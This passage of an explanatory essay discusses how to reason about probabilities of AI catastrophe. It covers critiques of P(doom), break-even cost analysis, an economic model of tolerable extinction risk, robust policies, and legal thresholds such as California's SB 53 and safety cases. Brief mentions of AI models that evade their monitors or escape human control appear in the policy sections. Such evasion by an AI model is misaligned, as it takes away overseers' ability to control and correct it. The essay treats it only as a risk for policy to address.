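Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities. They largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities for questions such as whether people will land on Mars before 2050. One event isn't enough to tell whether a 20% forecast was right, but researchers can score many such forecasts together.

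This kind of scoring can also show when forecasters exaggerate rare risks, if organisers choose suitable questions. The imaginary test needs so many forecasts partly because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the events. If every question concerned a rare event, about a hundred questions could be enough to distinguish between forecasts as far apart as the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. But skill at those questions might not carry over to forecasting AI catastrophe.

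Commenters on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objected that governments can't avoid judging how likely a risk is. A government with limited money has to decide how much to spend on AI risk and how much on pandemics or floods, and its choice implies a view of how likely each one is. Without a stated probability, that view is harder to criticise. Even Narayanan and Kapoor use an approximate number when they discuss Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They consider that about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a figure of about 0.015%.

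Uncertainty also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but they have no reference class or tested model for that forecast either. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) criticises the idea that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of Covid-19 cases and others trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. The first group was right, but this is one case chosen with hindsight. The AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

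### What remains of the argument

These replies do not meet the demand for a justification. A survey median does not explain why a company must not release a model. Evidence from a trial that a model helped novices plan a biological attack would be a better reason, because opponents could examine the trial.

The burden of proof is more debatable. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and people whom an AI system might harm can reasonably object to a risk they never accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that "experts say 10%" is not enough to justify a costly law, but their argument does not show that the risk is low.

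Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. *At a glance*, a guide to their work with entries up to August 2026, still lists the essay as foundational. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they added that nobody can be sure even whether some policies would help or harm. They also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show its true probability to be zero, and contrasted it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answered that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

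Narayanan and Kapoor have since described when they would accept restrictions and what would prove them wrong. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification, especially if it burdens people who did not cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They acknowledged that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, although freely available models are only months behind. They also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with forecasters who expect much faster change. In it, they agreed that their own view will have failed if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can.

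### Asking what probability would be enough

Break-even analysis avoids estimating the risk at the start. It asks how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. If a measure costs C, prevents a share r of catastrophes, and each catastrophe would cause a loss L, the break-even probability is:

p = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose the catastrophe is a million deaths and a government values preventing each death at $10 million, so that L is $10 trillion.

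| Measure | Cost | Share of catastrophes prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | $1 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| Less effective testing programme | $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Pause in AI development | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |

If Ruth's range of 11.4–21.4% and Omar's of 1.6–11.6% refer to this catastrophe, both should support either testing programme. Omar should reject the pause, while Ruth cannot decide, because her range includes the 20% threshold for supporting it. Narrowing the ranges would therefore help them decide about the pause but not about testing.

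The hardest number to find is often r. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology pointed out that policymakers can't learn from a total probability what a measure would change. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still have to deflect it. Similarly, someone who gives a low P(doom) may already be assuming that governments will adopt the measure under discussion.

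### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply similar reasoning to the decision to build AI that automates all work. In one of their models, this AI takes over and raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but has a probability p of killing everyone immediately. Let W be the total of future well-being, with later years discounted by 3% a year. Extinction counts as zero, so a planner acting for humanity would be indifferent when:

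(1 − p) × W(with AI) = W(without AI)

The highest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − W(without AI) ÷ W(with AI). It depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption adds less well-being as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

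| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk of extinction | Tolerable risk if people start out less well off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner use a risk aversion of 1.5 as their baseline because most empirical estimates are above 1. At 1.5, the superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would be too high to accept, but at 1, even the AI experts' 3% would be easily acceptable. The other inputs matter much less. With risk aversion at 1.5, growth of 5% instead of 30% lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.11%, and a discount rate of 0.2% lowers it to 0.08%.

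The thresholds also depend on how far current consumption exceeds the level at which life has no value in the model. The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so faster growth could add almost nothing. The last column of the table shows the results if current consumption is 100 times that level instead. This change, which reflects no new evidence about AI, makes the tolerable risk 22 times as high at a risk aversion of 1.5.

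Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should pay to remove the risk if AI is coming anyway. With a risk aversion of 1, the model's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But consumption in the model grows so fast that it would return to its starting level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their results support spending more if the risk is close to the usual estimates, but the share of income they calculate depends on this fast growth, so it is a poor guide to a budget today.

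### Measures that help under several threat models

A policymaker who cannot choose between threat models can look for measures that help under all of them. In their joint article for Asterisk, the two camps support stronger protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, disclosure of safety measures and more technical expertise in government. A whistleblower could, for example, report a model that evades its monitors, poor safeguards against weapons misuse, or an ordinary product that harms its users.

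Whether a ban on publishing model weights raises or lowers the risk depends on which account of AI is right. If the main danger is loss of control, keeping powerful models in a few hands makes them easier to monitor. If AI is a normal technology, the ban concentrates power and deprives defenders of useful tools. Suppose the ban lowers the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points if loss of control is the right account, raises it by one point if AI is a normal technology, and otherwise has no effect. Ruth gives these two accounts probabilities of 25% and 30%, so on her estimates the ban lowers the risk by 0.45 points. Omar gives them 2% and 70%, so on his it raises the risk by 0.64 points.

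Both would support a reporting rule that lowers the risk by 0.1 points under every account. But if Ruth is right, settling for the rule means giving up most of the ban's benefit. Adopting only measures that everyone supports can therefore exclude the ones that matter most under one account.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Not all of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals meet that second condition. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they advise governments to pursue open model releases cautiously and be ready to change course, while admitting that these releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. This advice makes sense only to someone who thinks loss of control is fairly unlikely, or who expects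 enough warning to reverse the policy.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for "optionality", which means preparing governments to act in a broad range of scenarios. LawAI assumes there is "a real possibility" that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and that its effects are deeply uncertain. *Radical Optionality* adds that waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved carries its own risks. "A real possibility" is still a judgment of likelihood, but people who say 5% and people who say 50% can both accept it.

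### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss from human extinction. The loss is then so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction could outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the reward for believing is infinite.

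Most of the disputed estimates are not tiny. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology noted that Yudkowsky's case rests on a very high probability, so it does not need this argument. The two sides in the 2023 debate ended with estimates of 0.12% and 20%, both above the 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage that nuclear regulators already treat as significant.

The objection has more force against a single measure, which may change the risk very little. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive today would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. A $1 billion programme would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 80 million. Nobody can detect such a small effect or rule out that the programme raises the risk by as much, for example by speeding up AI research. Its supporters therefore need evidence of a larger effect.

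### Thresholds in place of a total

Lawmakers and AI companies mostly avoid relying on a total probability of catastrophe by specifying a harm, a capability or a standard of proof. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The largest developers have to publish how they assess and reduce these risks.

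The law gives no number for "material", but it reflects judgments about likelihood. Legislators spared smaller developers most of the duties, treating the risk from them as too low to justify the burden. The law focuses on single incidents, so it leaves out gradual disempowerment. Because its threshold is 50 deaths, people can support it without believing in extinction risk. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a disaster with a similar death toll, or $100 billion in damage, more likely than not by 2050.

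Reporting duties could improve later estimates, but only if they cover the relevant incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It says the European duty also has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it broadly so that similar incidents are reported.

Companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by using capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers can partly measure this ability, but the company has to judge how likely anyone is to use it for an attack. A company that requires no extra safeguards below the threshold is treating the remaining risk as acceptable. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the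 model had crossed such a threshold. It needed to show only that the possibility of an attack justified the safeguards, not that an attack was likely.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil platforms. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would stop any attempt to use it. "Safe enough" implies a probability. Aircraft regulators set theirs at roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

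Suppose reviewers approve a safety case once they are 99% confident that it is sound. If companies release 20 models a year on that basis and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one approved case is wrong. Most mistakes would not lead to a catastrophe. The 99% is a credence, so reviewers who believe in different threat models may disagree about whether the same evidence is enough to reach it.
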